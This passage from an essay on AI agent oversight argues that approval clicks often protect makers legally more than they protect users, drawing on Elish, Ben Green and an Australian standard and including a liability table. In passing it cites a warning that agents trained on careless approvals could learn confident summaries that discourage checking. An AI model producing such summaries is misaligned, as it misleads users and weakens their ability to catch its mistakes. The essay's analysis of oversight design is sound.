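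The developer's position is similar in one way, because the log records her click precisely but not that the agent had sent her forty similar requests in an hour, or that the maker had chosen the dialog. She has more control than the operators at Three Mile Island did, because she chose the agent and could have restricted its access. The comparison fits better for an employee whose manager tells her to use an agent and expects her to keep up with it. Elish's case studies show how blame can be misplaced but not how often this happens, and sometimes the person nearest to an accident was careless.

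Ben Green objects to the rules that require human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 policies with research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies can then do harm by making a flawed system seem safe enough to use, while the agency and the vendor point to the human as the safeguard.

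Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal. Green wrote about governments, which can impose decisions on people who have no alternative, so his argument applies less directly to a developer who chooses her own tools. But one could reasonably ask a company that cites an approval button as a safeguard to show evidence that the button works.

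### What an approval still gives the user

Defenders of approval can reply that even a rarely used veto is worth keeping, because it lets the developer refuse a command she happens to notice. Many of her refusals may have nothing to do with danger. She may know that a colleague needs the old files until Friday, or that a customer has asked her not to send any more emails. An automated reviewer can't infer such facts from the command, and Anthropic's classifier often misjudged what users had authorized.

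An approval also leaves a record. DTA's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, calls for logs that support review, approval and accountability. After an accident, such a log can show what the agent proposed and what was on the user's screen. This may help the user as much as the developer, for example by proving that the approval request never mentioned the live database.

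These are good reasons to keep some approvals, but fewer and better ones. A veto works only if its owner is paying attention at least some of the time. The record can be kept without a click, since the same standard suggests letting a system run on its own while people observe it and step in when necessary. A record of careless approvals can also mislead. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if makers train agents on users' approvals, careless clicks could reward plans that are easy to skim and confident summaries that discourage checking.

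### Protection without prevention

The developer's legal interest can conflict with the user's safety. In the earlier database example, the expected loss was $1,000. Suppose the developer would have to pay for the whole loss if its agent never asked for approval, and that an approval shifts some of the remaining loss to the user. As before, the reviewer catches 13.6% of dangers and a backup saves 90% of the loss.

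| Safeguard | Expected loss | Maker pays | User pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Approval that moves half of the remaining loss | $864 | $432 | $432 |
| Approval that moves 95% of it | $864 | $43 | $821 |
| Backup | $100 | $100 | $0 |

The approval prevents the same amount of harm regardless of who bears the loss. If courts let it shift half of the loss to the user, the maker is still better off providing the backup. Once it shifts more than about 88%, the approval becomes cheaper for the maker, although it leaves more than eight times as much harm. The shares are invented, and a maker also has to consider its reputation, but the example shows why it matters that a warning doesn't excuse an unsafe design. If the maker remains liable for losses that a backup would have prevented, it can't save money by asking for approval instead.
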